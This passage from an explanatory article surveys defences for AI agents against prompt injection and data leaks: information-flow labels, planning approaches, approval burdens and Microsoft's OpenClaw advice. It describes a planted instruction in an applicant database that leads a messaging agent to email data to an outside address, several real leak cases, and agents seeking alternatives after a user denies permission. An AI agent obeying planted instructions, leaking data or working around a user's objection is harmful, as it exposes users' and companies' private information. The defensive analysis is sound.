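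No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance where attackers will hide instructions, so it would have to either distrust more data, and probably complete fewer tasks, or risk missing an attack.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in 2026. FIDES records the labels and the policy decision for each call, so a blocked transfer leaves a log entry with a reason. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a customer database, FIDES will let the agent send its contents anywhere.

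### Fewer approvals, and agents that call other agents

The software can ask a person to approve a blocked action instead of letting it fail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts approvals as well as completed tasks. Its fairest comparison is with an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action, as many commercial agents do. The figures are for AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

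| Agent | Approvals in all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks every time | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is an improved version of FIDES that tells the agent what the rules are so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, a user who doesn't notice hidden text in the email endorses that text too. The test measured how often an agent asks for approval. It assumed that people approve every harmless request and stop every attack, so it didn't measure how well they make those decisions.

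The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a three-agent system in which each agent had CaMeL but no data policies. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent Julie the summary and also emailed a copy to an outside address.

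The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The fix made the agents somewhat less useful, though the effect was small for the strongest models.

Planning everything in advance is also harder when an agent controls a whole desktop, because the plan has to account for every pop-up window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

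### Which leaks the rules would stop

Information-flow control targets prompt injection, and its usual rules miss some other leaks. FIDES normally lets an agent send data if the recipients are allowed to read it or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. Research on over-sharing suggests that agents can disclose data by mistake in a trusted context, although Costa and colleagues reason that such disclosures must be intentional. The notes that leaked to Volono Labs came from the agent's own company, so this rule would let the agent send them. A company worried about such mistakes would have to check every time whether the recipients are allowed to read the data, which would cause more interruptions.

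FIDES also doesn't normally treat a call to the model as a transfer, so it wouldn't have stopped the NordLayer assistant from sending passwords to its provider. The table applies each kind of rule to cases from earlier sections.

| Leak | Permitted domains | Permitted accounts or tenants | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sent to an unknown server (*Silent Egress*) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
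| File uploaded to a stranger's account on a permitted service (Cowork) | Missed | Stopped | Stopped, if the file is labelled |
| Credentials uploaded to the developer's own public repository (Nx) | Missed | Missed | Missed, because a separate script uploaded them |
| Passwords sent to the model provider (NordLayer) | Missed | Missed | Missed by the usual checks |
| Meeting notes sent to a client (Volono Labs) | Missed | Missed | Stopped only if the software always checks the readers |

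### Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft said that OpenClaw isn't appropriate for an ordinary workstation and that most organisations may do best not to deploy it. For those that want to test it, Microsoft recommended a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts created only for the agent and no sensitive data. It also recommended limiting outgoing traffic to destinations the business needs, reviewing the agent's saved instructions for unexpected changes, and expecting to rebuild the machine regularly.

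Narrowing an agent's access and destinations limits the damage from a leak and makes the logs easier to read. If the agent runs on a computer that nobody else uses, no employee's browsing can hide its connections. If it has no reason to read stored passwords, an alert about credential access is a much stronger sign of trouble than the same alert on a developer's laptop.

Microsoft's advice also rules out much of what people want from OpenClaw. An assistant can't answer its user's mail without access to it, and it can't do important work if it has only unimportant data. Microsoft doesn't estimate how much usefulness users would lose. Its advice suits a trial of the software better than everyday use.

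### The case for broad access

Strict rules block some of the tasks people most want to delegate to agents. Costa and colleagues examined FIDES's failures and found that the checks had mostly worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Real and forged bills both arrive as untrusted text, so a rule that blocks forged bills also blocks real ones.

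*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for alternatives after a user denies permission. This helps when the agent can finish the job without the sensitive data, but not when the user objected to the action itself.

If the company asks a person to approve each exception, the person may stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Most of the reports don't involve leaks, and because they cover only cases that went wrong, they can't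 show how often people approve something harmful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. But users who stop approving individual actions may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others.

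Better approval prompts might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most commercial ones show a raw command on a single line. With labels, a prompt could tell the employee that the landlord isn't allowed to read Ana Ruiz's payment history.

People could also set the rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests rules about everyday consequences, such as spending money or sending private information, with people who have no software background. It measures how many harmful actions the rules block, how many required actions the agent still completes, and how much time people spend on prompts. A company that narrows its agents' access needs all three figures, because a rule that stops every leak may also stop necessary work or take up the time the agent was supposed to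 save.
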